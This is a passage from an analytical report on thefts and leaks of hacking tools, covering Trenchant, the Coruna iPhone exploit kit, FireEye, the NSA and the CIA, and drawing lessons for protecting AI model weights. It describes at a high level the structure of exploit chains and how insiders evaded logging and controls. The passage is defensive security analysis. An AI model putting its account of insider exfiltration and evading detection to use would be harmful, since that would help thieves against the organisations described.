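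None of these sums includes the harm to people whose devices were attacked with the tools. When Williams pleaded guilty, the US attorney for Washington, DC said that buyers had "likely used" the tools against numerous victims, but the government has not publicly identified any. The intelligence agencies' statement on the damage is sealed.

On the day of the sentencing, the American government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) invokes a law against the theft of American trade secrets, which the government had never used before, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Treasury also sanctioned several associates, including a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked hospitals with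 ransomware. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the Treasury said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

The sanctions freeze any property these people and firms have in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with them. They should make a sale like Williams's riskier for the next seller. It is less clear how much they hurt a Russian broker whose advertised customers include its own government. The State Department thinks Zelenyuk probably set up the Emirati company partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks.

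### Williams's explanation

Williams wrote to the court that he had suffered from anxiety, burnout and years of depression, with symptoms that began in early 2020. His wife described a growing workload and the strain of supporting staff through a restructuring. His brother wrote that Williams felt financial pressure as the family's only earner. Williams acknowledged that depression and burnout had not caused his crimes, but said they were why his judgement was poor.

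Prosecutors were unsympathetic to the financial part of Williams's explanation. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, including over $775,000 in 2024. In the same period he spent about $1.3 million on what they called "indulgent items": holidays costing more than $718,000, a Tesla, a Porsche, jewellery and the down payment on the house. His lawyer replied that Williams was trying to make up for his absences from his wife and children. He could have been both exhausted and greedy, but his salary makes it hard to believe that he needed the money.

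Williams's lawyer also tried to limit his client's responsibility. He called the tools "commercial products" that the government had not classified, and said there was no evidence that Williams "knew or intended" that Operation Zero would resell them to the Russian government or any other. Intent matters in law, and prosecutors did not charge Williams with espionage. But the argument does little to show that he could not have foreseen such a resale, because Operation Zero named the Russian government as a customer in its advertising.

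The lawyer also said that Williams had access to everything Trenchant made but sold only the tools he believed were "least likely to create harm". Outsiders cannot test this, because the details are secret. The claim has some support, since he took eight components in three years and no known price was close to the $20 million that Operation Zero was offering for the best phone exploits. But a thief who wanted to avoid notice might also have taken little. Brokers also pay for tools that work against widely used devices, so $2 million would be an odd price for nearly harmless ones. Prosecutors said the tools could have given access to millions of devices, and reporting has since linked Trenchant to Coruna, a leaked kit for attacking iPhones.

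Even if Williams sincerely tried to choose the safest tools, he lost control over their use once he sent them. He should have realized this when he discovered the South Korean broker.

### Rank, time and detection

The main facts of the two cases compare as follows.

| | NSO | Trenchant |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's position | Senior programmer, under six months at the firm | Long-serving employee, general manager from October 2024 |
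| What he took | Source code of three products and other data, in one afternoon | Eight exploit components, over about three years |
| Barrier he got past | A program that blocked external drives | A network with no internet connection |
| Time until he was caught | 37 days after the copying | About 40 months after he first approached the broker |
| Who raised the alarm | The would-be buyer | The FBI |
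| Money | Asked for $50 million, received nothing | Promised up to $4 million, received about $1.3 million |
| Prison sentence | Five years | 87 months |

Employees did not need high rank to reach the most valuable material. Isakov, a recent hire in a supporting role, took the source code of NSO's products. The number of accounts that can read the files is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of senior managers, which would badly understate how many people could have stolen them. At NSO, at least one whole team had more access than its work required.

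Williams's seniority probably helped him most after the theft. He could see the logs, he supervised the inquiry, and the FBI consulted him about how the network functioned. He also knew the trade better than Isakov, who had to search online for spyware buyers and was turned in by the person he found. Williams went to a broker that regularly bought exploits, published its prices and had no reason to report a good deal to an American contractor.

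That difference in buyers may explain more of the gap between 37 days and 40 months than any difference in security. As far as the public record shows, neither company's own controls caught the thief. NSO learned of its loss because Isakov approached the wrong person, and Trenchant because its code turned up abroad. If Isakov had found a discreet buyer and Operation Zero's customers had been more careful, both firms might still be unaware of the thefts.

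The false stories that both men told also make thefts of this kind hard to count. Isakov posed as an outside hacker, and if his files had appeared online with that claim, NSO might well have looked for a break-in like the one at Hacking Team. Trenchant did suspect an insider, but the wrong one. A company's first statement about who stole from it is weak evidence of whether the thief was an insider or an outsider.

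Nobody has published evidence that a state recruited or directed either man, so both belong in RAND's class OC3, with other lone insiders. But being a customer of a broker that advertised for sellers was enough to put the Russian government in a position to obtain Trenchant's tools without recruiting anyone there. Once such a market exists, a defence that stops only state-run operations still leaves states able to buy what insiders steal.

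Both thieves were also willing to sell what they stole for far less than it was worth to its owners. Isakov asked $50 million for material that prosecutors valued at hundreds of millions. Williams received about $1.3 million for eight tools, two of which he valued at $35 million. A thief pays none of the development costs, so almost any price is profit. A company that estimates the asking price from what its secrets cost to produce may therefore underestimate how many buyers could afford them.

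### What vetting could have found

After Isakov's arrest, Globes complained that Israeli security companies investigate candidates in depth while technology firms hire people "with almost no checking". Nothing published suggests that a deeper check would have stopped him, as news reports mention no earlier offence or suspicious contact. Closer attention after he was hired looks more promising, because he tampered with a security program in his fourth month but did not use the resulting gap on a large scale until his sixth.

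Williams's case is stronger evidence against relying on vetting, because he looked like a very safe hire on paper. He had served in the air force reserves and spent years at an intelligence agency, working to keep foreign spies out of classified networks. An FBI official described Trenchant as a "cleared" defence contractor, meaning the government trusts it with classified work.

That background offered so little protection because screening at hiring tells an employer about a person's past, and Williams changed afterwards. He approached Operation Zero about fifteen years after he entered intelligence work and six years after he joined the private company. By his own account, his troubles began in 2020. A check in 2016 could not have found a depression that had not started or a crime he may not yet have considered.

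Repeated checks might have worked better, but Williams would have been difficult to catch that way too. Employers looking for signs of corruption often ask whether someone lives beyond their means. His spending on luxuries was well below his pay for the same years, and a Porsche is not suspicious when its owner earns over $700,000 a year. A check of his bank accounts might have shown the converted cryptocurrency, if it had covered all of them, including the ones in Australia.

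Two thefts cannot measure how well vetting works, because the public hears about the people it failed to stop and almost never about those it kept out. The thefts do show that a trusted background is a bad reason to exempt someone from the controls that apply to everyone else. That matters for AI developers, which, as Constantin reported, are hiring from American intelligence to protect themselves against spies. The new recruits will know a great deal about how such thefts happen, but so did Williams, who explained his own to the FBI. Two-party approval for copying, or monitoring by someone outside his control, would have made his theft harder without requiring anyone to judge his character correctly.

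## Coruna: where a leaked iPhone exploit kit ended up

Coruna is an iPhone exploit kit that Williams's employer, Trenchant, may have helped to build. In 2025 Google found it in use by a surveillance vendor's customer, then by a suspected Russian espionage group and then by Chinese criminals. By November 2026 criminals were spreading it through online adverts in dozens of countries.

### Five chains for four years of iPhones

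Most public knowledge of the kit comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March. The kit contains 23 exploits, which combine into five complete chains. It works on iPhones running iOS 13.0 (released in September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). The phone's owner only has to open a web page. Code hidden in the page identifies the phone's model and iOS version, and the kit then loads the exploits that fit.

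| Stage | Exploits | What the stage does |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 5 | Lets the attacker read and change the memory of the web page's process |
| Pointer authentication bypass | 5 | Defeats a check in Apple's chips against tampering with a running program |
| Sandbox escape | 2 | Breaks out of the compartment that isolates web pages |
| Kernel | 6 | Takes control of the core of the operating system (one of the six only leaks information) |
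| Page protection bypass | 5 | Defeats a last layer that guards memory even after the kernel has fallen |

Most stages need several exploits because each works on only some versions of iOS. The five browser exploits cover consecutive ranges of versions from iOS 13 to 17.2.1, so the developers evidently had a new flaw ready each time Apple fixed the old one. Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, told *Wired* that the kit took millions of dollars to develop (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*).

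### Three users within a year

In February 2025, Google captured part of an iPhone exploit chain that a surveillance vendor's customer was using. Google has not named the customer or the vendor. Apple had fixed the browser flaw in that chain more than a year earlier, on 22 January 2024.

That summer the same code appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops, local services and sellers of industrial equipment. The code attacked only selected iPhones in one geographic area. Google attributes the campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group that it tracks as UNC6353. Google recovered three browser exploits before the server went offline, and it helped Ukraine's computer emergency team clean up the sites.

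At the end of the year, Google found the kit on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever it was. Google attributes them to UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China. On at least one occasion, the group put a debug version of the kit online, which left all the exploits and their internal names readable. This let Google obtain the full kit and learn what its developers had probably called it.

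The criminals had kept the exploits, which were the costly part of the kit and needed no changes, but installed an implant made for theft. It searched the owner's notes for phrases such as "bank account", read QR codes in saved pictures and came with modules for 18 cryptocurrency apps. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google suspects that a language model wrote some of the code's comments. Lookout, another phone security company, also found that someone had used a language model to customise the kit, CyberScoop reported. Criminals used Coruna on the fake Chinese sites to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices, according to *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026).

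Google established only the order in which it noticed the kit's three users. It says that how the kit spread "is unclear", though it suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* describes the kit as moving from the vendor's customer to Russian hackers and then to the criminals. But a single broker could have sold copies to all three, and the criminals could have had theirs before the Russians did. It is also uncertain whether the first two users had the whole kit, because Google recovered only parts of it from them.

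The debug version was readable and contained internal names, which suggests that the criminals got the kit, perhaps through several sellers, from someone with access to the developers' own files. Someone who had only recorded an attack on a phone would have captured the scrambled code that the kit normally delivers.

### Who built it

iVerify had been tracking Coruna independently and published its findings on the same day as Google. Its statements that day varied in strength. iVerify's *First Known Mass iOS Attack* (2026) mentions only similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the American government. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) calls the builder "very likely the United States", and a summary line in the same document drops the "very likely".

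One of Cole's arguments is that the code's detailed comments are, according to Google, written in native English. That does little to distinguish the United States from its closest allies, and Trenchant itself had staff in London and Sydney. Cole's other argument is that the code resembles modules that others have publicly attributed to the American government. This could be much stronger evidence, depending on how close the resemblance is and whether those attributions were right.

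Coruna's best-documented resemblance is to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023 after noticing odd traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that Triangulation's operators had exploited as zero-days. Russian officials alleged that the NSA ran the campaign, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

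Kaspersky was sceptical of the link at first. Its researcher Boris Larin said the evidence available in early March was insufficient, because "shared vulnerabilities alone don't prove shared authorship" (quoted in Lakshmanan, 2026). Details of both flaws had long been public, and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing Triangulation's code, so Coruna's developers could have done the same.

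Kaspersky changed its mind after it examined the kit, which it could download because some of the addresses in Google's report still worked. Kaspersky's *Coruna* concludes that one of the kernel exploits is an updated version of the one in Triangulation. The strongest evidence is that this exploit contains checks it does not need. Apple fixed the flaws it uses in a test version of iOS 16.5, yet it checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023. Kaspersky found that the kit's kernel exploits share the same source code, so checks the developers had added for newer exploits also appeared in the old one when they recompiled it. An outsider working from published descriptions of the flaws would be unlikely to include those checks.

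Kaspersky said in a press release that it was confident the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both campaigns. It was slightly more cautious in its technical article, writing that Triangulation's operators used an earlier version of the framework "at least to some extent". Kaspersky has an interest in the matter because it was a victim of Triangulation, but it gives specific technical reasons and initially doubted the connection. Its analysis makes common authorship likely but doesn't name the builder, and the link to the NSA rests on the Russian officials' allegation.

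Two former employees of L3Harris, Trenchant's parent company, told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. Both knew the company's iPhone tools, according to the passage Schneier quotes, and spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to discuss their work. Their account fits iVerify's view and is more specific than anything in the code. But no document or named witness has confirmed it, and "in part" could mean anything from one exploit to nearly the whole kit.

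### No public proof that Williams sold it

Nothing on the public record ties Coruna to the eight components that Williams sold, which the court papers do not identify. Smalley writes that the kit has been "directly tied" to his actions, but gives no evidence. Schneier describes TechCrunch's account of how the United States lost the kit as speculation. The notes to *Matthias Frielingsdorf on the Mysterious Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Discovery*, a podcast with an iVerify researcher, describe the link to Williams as a "gut feeling".

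The circumstances make that feeling reasonable. Williams sold a Russian broker exploits from a company that reportedly built part of the kit. The newest iOS version that Coruna attacks dates from December 2023, the same month he agreed to his $2 million sale. He also knew that at least some of his code had gone from that broker to others.

Other explanations fit the same facts. Any of Trenchant's government customers that held a copy could have lost it, or a second employee could have stolen it. The first user Google saw was a surveillance vendor's customer, which is not the user one would first expect to have tools sold to a Russian broker, although brokers can resell to anyone. The matching date is weak evidence because it would fit any theft from around that time. A court could settle the question by unsealing the descriptions of the eight items. Until then, the claim that Coruna leaked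 through Williams is a guess, although it is plausible that Trenchant helped build it.

### What patching did, and for whom

Once several groups had copies of Coruna, nobody could recall them. Google added the known websites to Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous pages, but criminals could register new ones. Apple stopped Coruna from working on the latest version of iOS by fixing the flaws it exploited, and did not have to find the stolen copies or know who held them. The developer of a stolen AI model could not do the same, because the weights do not depend on a flaw in someone else's product.

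An exploit chain fails if any necessary link fails, which helps the defender. According to Google's list, two of Coruna's page protection exploits still worked on iOS 17.3, but that version fixed the last browser flaw the kit used, so the kit could not break into phones running it. Apple had released that update 13 months before Google first saw Coruna in use, so every victim of the three campaigns Google observed was using software for which a newer version that blocked the kit existed.

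iPhone owners who kept installing minor updates but stayed on iOS 15 could remain exposed. Google's example of an infection is an iPhone XR running iOS 15.8.5, and Google lists the relevant browser flaw as fixed in iOS 16.2. For people who could not update, Google recommended Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts what the phone can do. The kit stops if it detects that setting.

Nobody has published a count of the phones that stayed vulnerable. Kaspersky cites "millions of users with unpatched devices" but does not explain the figure. iVerify's scans measure infections rather than vulnerable phones. In its 2026 report, described by Smalley, iVerify found 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans and 0.7 per 1,000 scans at companies. It attributes the difference partly to companies that force their staff to update.

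About three quarters of the infections it detected involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, a second leaked kit that became public the same month. If that share holds among consumers, the two kits account for about 0.8 infections per 1,000 scans. People who use a free scanner are not a random sample of iPhone owners, so this rate may not hold for iPhones worldwide.

Meanwhile, criminals found ways to use the kit against more people. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation between May and November 2026. The operation targeted people in over 47 countries and could infect a vulnerable iPhone as soon as its owner opened the advertised page. On 16 November other attackers hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations and used them to deliver Coruna and DarkSword. ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone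 Exploit Frame* (2026) describes another campaign that month, in which casino sites used an invisible frame to send older iPhones to Coruna.

These operations also show how attackers work around patches. DarkSword covers iOS 18.4 to 18.7, much newer versions than Coruna can attack, and the advertising operation's software chose a kit based on the visitor's iOS version. Roshan and Stein found references to two more kits, one of them for phones already patched against DarkSword, though important files were missing from the copy they obtained. Kaspersky found that Coruna's developers had also kept adding exploits, writing two of the kernel exploits after Triangulation was discovered. Each patch makes particular exploits useless on updated phones, but an attacker with a working framework can add new ones to it.

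On 30 November 2026, WhatsApp announced that users on vulnerable versions of iOS would have to update within weeks, and that it would log out people whose phones showed signs of infection. Telegram had issued a similar warning days earlier. Neither company named the exploit kits involved, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) identifies Coruna and DarkSword as the likely cause. Apple had patched the last browser flaw that Coruna exploits almost three years before the announcement.

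## FireEye, the NSA and the CIA: losses at better-defended organisations

Three organisations with more skill, money and reason to protect themselves than the surveillance vendors have also lost hacking tools: FireEye, an American security company; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic espionage; and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Their losses are relevant because an AI developer could attribute the vendors' breaches to carelessness, such as Hacking Team leaving an old device online for one remaining user, and reply that it takes security more seriously.

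FireEye, the NSA and the CIA are not surveillance vendors. FireEye used its tools to test its customers' defences, and the agencies used theirs for their own spying. These cases cannot show how often well-defended organisations lose their tools, because those that kept them safe did not make the news. They are still useful for seeing whether competence and money are enough to prevent a theft and, if not, how else they help.

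### FireEye: in through a supplier's update

FireEye investigated other organisations' breaches. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that it handled more than 1,000 in 2020. Attackers breached FireEye itself through Orion, network-monitoring software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. In October 2019 they added harmless code to Orion as a trial run. They then put a backdoor into updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it.

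The attackers made the change during the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, so nobody reading the source code would have seen it. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the altered updates also carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The attackers got into FireEye because it had followed the standard advice to install updates.

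Once installed, the backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers. It disguised its traffic as Orion's own and tried to disable security products on a list of nearly 50. The attackers ignored most of the organisations they could now enter and concentrated on roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. There they stole passwords and digital keys, then logged in as employees. At FireEye they might work for three hours one day and then not return for a week.

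FireEye discovered the intruders by investigating an alert in late November 2020 that one employee's account had registered a second phone. Staff needed a password and a code sent to a registered phone to connect from outside. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, according to the *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered the second phone.

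FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. They exhausted nearly every other lead before they took apart the company's SolarWinds software and found the backdoor. The update they examined had 18,000 files and yielded more than a million lines of low-level code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

By then the attackers had been inside FireEye's systems for several months, and no government agency had exposed the campaign. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, wondered whether the country would still not know about it without FireEye. Mandia thought someone would have discovered the campaign eventually, because the officials he told were not surprised. They had noticed odd behaviour on some networks but had not found the cause.

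The attackers stole FireEye's "red team" tools, which imitate real attacks to test customers' defences. FireEye (2020) said they ranged from simple scripts to complete attack frameworks. The company had already released many of them to the public, and none contained a zero-day exploit.

FireEye announced the theft on 8 December, before it knew how the attackers had got in. Alongside the announcement it released countermeasures, mostly detection rules that let other organisations' security software recognise the stolen tools. Mandia said that day that there were more than 300 countermeasures, in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2020), and by late February he said there were more than 500. The American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020) that the tools could help someone take control of a system, but said it had received no reports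 of misuse. Mandia said in February 2021 that FireEye had still seen no attacker use them.

### How strong FireEye's attackers were

FireEye later attributed the campaign to APT29, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointed anywhere else. Microsoft's engineers had estimated that the whole effort required at least 1,000 people.

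That is also the number of specialists in RAND's top attacker class, OC5. But RAND's figure is for a single operation, while Microsoft's estimate covers the work on SolarWinds and on all the later victims, of which FireEye was only one. The attackers spent a few hours a week on FireEye. It probably faced something closer to a standard operation by a leading state, RAND's OC4, helped by a backdoor that had taken far more resources to prepare. Microsoft was also a victim, so it had some interest in describing the attackers as formidable.

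Senator Ron Wyden objected to that description at the hearing. He called cutting software like Orion off from the outside world "network security 101". The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, had also installed Orion, but on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, confirmed that Orion did not need the internet for its regular work.

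Mandia was unconvinced. He said his company ran more than 600 simulated attacks a year and that a firewall, which filters the traffic entering and leaving a network, had never stopped one. Isolating the server would still have made this backdoor useless, and FireEye, despite its expertise, had evidently not done it. But the attackers also broke into some victims by trying passwords exposed in earlier breaches, and Mandia expected them to find a new way in each time someone closed the last one.

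He also argued that the country should not expect small and medium-sized companies to defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service. This is reasonable for most businesses, but RAND's SL4 and SL5 require an organisation holding valuable weights to defend itself against one.

### The NSA: tools in public and a contractor's hoard

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had apparently come from the NSA. Its most harmful release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. EternalBlue let an attacker take over a vulnerable computer across a network without any action by the user. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many computers did not have it.

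Attackers soon built EternalBlue into programs that spread by themselves. In May 2017 one of these, WannaCry, locked files around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Russian hackers released another, NotPetya, in June. It entered Ukrainian companies through a corrupted update to an accounting program, then used EternalBlue to move between computers. Smith told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it damaged 10% of Ukraine's computers. Cash machines stopped working, shops could not take cards and television news stations went off the air. Another group of Russian hackers later used a corrupted software update against SolarWinds' customers.

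NotPetya spread using both EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected machines, so EternalBlue caused only part of the damage. Even so, no known leak from a surveillance vendor has caused comparable disruption. The NSA's greater skill made its tools more dangerous once they leaked.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's hacking tools. An insider could have taken them, or an outsider could have broken into the agency's network. The group could also have copied them from a computer that the NSA was using in an operation, without entering that network. Each route would call for a different defence, so the case offers little guidance on which defence an AI developer needs most.

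According to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019), suspicion fell on Harold Martin, a contractor whom the FBI arrested the same month the leaks began. VOA, the US government broadcaster, reported that October that nothing in the court filings explicitly linked him to the group. Martin was in custody when the later releases appeared, so he cannot have posted them himself. He could still have been the source, because someone could have received the files from him or stolen them, but prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to anyone.

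Martin held security clearances for two decades while working for at least seven contracting companies, and he took classified material home from the late 1990s until his arrest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), agents who searched his house and car seized six boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices that held, at a conservative estimate, 50 terabytes. Some of the marked documents lay in the open in his home office, and others were on the back seat and in the boot of the car, which he routinely parked in his driveway.

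The 50 terabytes figure covers all the data on the devices, and investigators had not yet worked out how much of it was classified. But the paper documents alone show that Martin could obtain material well beyond what his work required. One document set out plans for an operation against an enemy of the United States. Its heading restricted it to people with an "absolute need to know", and Martin had no part in the operation.

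Agents also found a letter, apparently written by Martin to his colleagues in 2007, telling them they were "missing most of the basics in security practice" and that "they" were already inside the perimeter. Prosecutors cited the letter as a sign of hostility, and Martin had an interest in thinking his colleagues incompetent. But he went on taking classified material for another nine years, which supports his criticism. Prosecutors said a trusted insider had managed "to defeat myriad, expensive controls".

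Martin pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison in July 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* explains that hoarding can do damage even if nobody else sees the files, because the government often has to treat stolen material as compromised and may have to change or abandon the programmes it describes. A developer that found its weights on an employee's home drive would also be unsure whether anyone else had obtained them, and training a replacement model would not reduce the risk from the old one.

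### The CIA: a thief it had already warned

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence from 2012 to 2016 and for a time also administered one of its servers. In March 2016, after a dispute with another developer, managers moved him to a different branch and took him off a project. In April he used his administrator privileges to regain control of the project. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes what followed.

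When the centre noticed, its leaders warned Schulte and ordered that administrator privileges pass from the developers to another division. But before he lost his own privileges, he had secretly opened an administrator session on a server, and it stayed open. On 20 April 2016, after his colleagues had gone home, he used the session to restore his privileges. He broke into the backups, copied the archives in which the centre developed its tools, returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

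He sent the files to WikiLeaks and wiped his home computer's drives on 5 May. WikiLeaks began publishing them on 7 March 2017, under the name Vault 7, and made 26 releases by November. Fortune (2024) reported that the releases revealed how the CIA broke into iPhones and Android phones and how it had tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

Prosecutors said Schulte acted out of revenge, and he does not seem to have asked for money. His case otherwise resembles that of Peter Williams at Trenchant. Both had administrators' rights, and both told the FBI how someone else could have taken the files. After the loss became known, Schulte came under suspicion much sooner than Williams did, probably because his earlier conflict with the centre made him an obvious person to question. The FBI interviewed him and searched his flat within the month.

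His lawyers argued that security was so poor that hundreds of employees or contractors may have had the same access, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*. At his first trial, in March 2020, the jury convicted him only of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. A second jury convicted him of the theft in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these crimes and for possessing child sexual abuse images. The leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars.

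### The CIA's verdict on itself

Much of the defence's argument about poor security came from the CIA. An internal task force had finished its inquiry in October 2017, and Senator Wyden obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department after prosecutors referred to it in court, The Washington Times (2020) reported. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls day-to-day security at the centre "woefully lax". The task force found that:

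- users shared administrators' passwords;
- the centre had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives;
- most of its sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, so people could reach far more than their own work;
- old data stayed available to users indefinitely;
- nobody monitored what users did on the network.

The CIA monitored users on its main office network, but the tools were on a separate development network. This was one of many "mission systems" that individual parts of the agency ran themselves for speed and flexibility. The agency's reviews of people with special privileges left out those on mission systems. Information about troubled employees was scattered among medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence staff, who did not always combine it.

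The development network had passed the CIA's certification and met all its requirements at the time, so an outside assessor who checked it against those requirements would have approved it.

Because there was no monitoring, the task force could not determine how much data Schulte had taken. It estimated at least 180 gigabytes and as much as 34 terabytes. According to an account of the trial in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, Schulte wanted to transfer one terabyte intact, and the CIA later became more certain of how much he had taken.

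The centre kept the final versions of its tools in a "Gold" folder, which was better protected than the rest of the archive. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because WikiLeaks was publishing older versions of tools when the newer ones in the folder would have been easier to use. Prosecutors later said that Schulte had copied the "entire" development archives, but they did not say whether that included the folder.

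The task force also thought that the folder's size, several terabytes, had made it harder to copy out. Frontier weights run to terabytes too, so their size might give them some protection, but it would be unwise to count on much, because the task force could not rule out that 34 terabytes had been stolen.

The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, ten and a half months after Schulte copied the files. In its most important admission, the task force wrote that if someone had stolen them for a hostile state and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

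### What the stronger defences bought

The NSA is missing from the table below because it has not said when or how it learned of its losses.

| Organisation | Time before it learned of the theft | How it found out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | 44 days after the break-in | The hacker announced it |
| NSO | About five weeks after the copying | The would-be buyer reported it |
| Trenchant | About two and a half years after the thief approached the broker | The FBI reported it |
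| FireEye | Several months after the break-in | Its own staff followed up an alert |
| CIA | Ten and a half months after the copying | WikiLeaks announced it |

FireEye took longer to discover its breach than Hacking Team or NSO, but those two found out quickly only because the thief wanted publicity or money. FireEye's attackers wanted neither and would presumably have stayed for as long as they could. FireEye is the only one of the five organisations whose own controls led to the discovery. Its tools had already been stolen, but the discovery let it warn everyone else within about two weeks and ended a campaign against many other organisations.

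FireEye's loss was also small, though its defences were only part of the reason. The attackers got its tools, but these were worth little because they contained no zero-days and FireEye quickly made them easier to detect. The CIA's centre, by contrast, had built its tools without preparing to limit the damage if they leaked. Microsoft lost some source code to the same attackers, but Smith told the senators that this did not threaten the company's security, because that security did not depend on keeping the code secret. Few developers of frontier models could say that their security does not depend on keeping their weights secret.

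Stronger protection may have reduced the CIA's loss, but it did not lead to earlier detection. The best-protected folder was apparently the one that was not stolen. The centre caught Schulte breaking a rule and acted within days, but it missed the session he had left open. On the public record, stronger protection brought the NSA neither earlier detection nor a smaller loss. Martin took files home for about twenty years, and the Shadow Brokers released tools that others used to cause enormous damage.

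Carelessness explains part of these losses, especially at the CIA, so it was not unique to the vendors. The task force wrote that the centre had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems, "in a press to meet growing and critical mission needs". Hacking Team's chief technology officer gave investigators almost the same explanation, but cited business needs instead of the mission. A frontier AI developer faces the same pressure to build quickly, and rivals and customers add to it, so it has more reason than the CIA to expect its staff to take such shortcuts.

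## How often vendors are breached, and which breaches stay hidden

A list of breaches shows how companies lose their tools but not how often, because it leaves out every company that lost nothing. Estimating the rate requires counting both the breaches and the companies that could have been breached. Both counts are rough for surveillance vendors, so any estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

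Only the loss of a vendor's core product (exploits, source code or finished spyware) resembles the loss of model weights, and several well-known breaches did not involve such a loss. Someone with Hacking Team's source code could build attacks from it, whereas a customer list can be used to embarrass a vendor and the governments that pay it, but not to break into a phone.

### Customer lists, chats and sales brochures

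Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces equipment for extracting data from seized phones. In January 2017 a hacker gave the news site Motherboard 900 gigabytes of Cellebrite's files. SecurityWeek's *Mobile Forensics Firm Cellebrite Hacked* says they included customers' usernames and passwords, databases and data from mobile devices. People had reportedly been trading the files in chat rooms. Cellebrite acknowledged that someone had hacked one of its external web servers.

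A month later the hacker published some of the company's phone-hacking tools. These were part of its core product, but some of the code was hardly secret. *Hacker Leaks Cellebrite's Phone-Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2017) reports that the hacker said much of the iPhone code was very similar to code from the "jailbreaking" scene, whose members break Apple's restrictions on iPhones and give their methods away. Jonathan Zdziarski, a forensic scientist, agreed that some of the files were nearly identical.

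In February 2024 someone anonymously posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor that hacks for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files included staff chats, contracts, product manuals and records of victims, but apparently no working tools. Nobody has publicly established who posted them. Many observers suspected an employee because staff complained about their pay in the chats, but an outsider could have copied and posted the same chats.

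Intellexa's commercial offer appeared on a crime forum in 2022. Its internal documents, sales material and training videos later leaked to journalists at Inside Story, Haaretz and the WAV Research Collective, who spent months on them. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) draws on a selection of this material. Amnesty's announcement, *“Intellexa Leaks” investigation provides further evidence of spyware threats to human rights* (2025), also warns of a new Intellexa product, Aladdin, that can infect phones through online adverts. Phone makers can use this information to look for such attacks, but it is not enough to carry one out.

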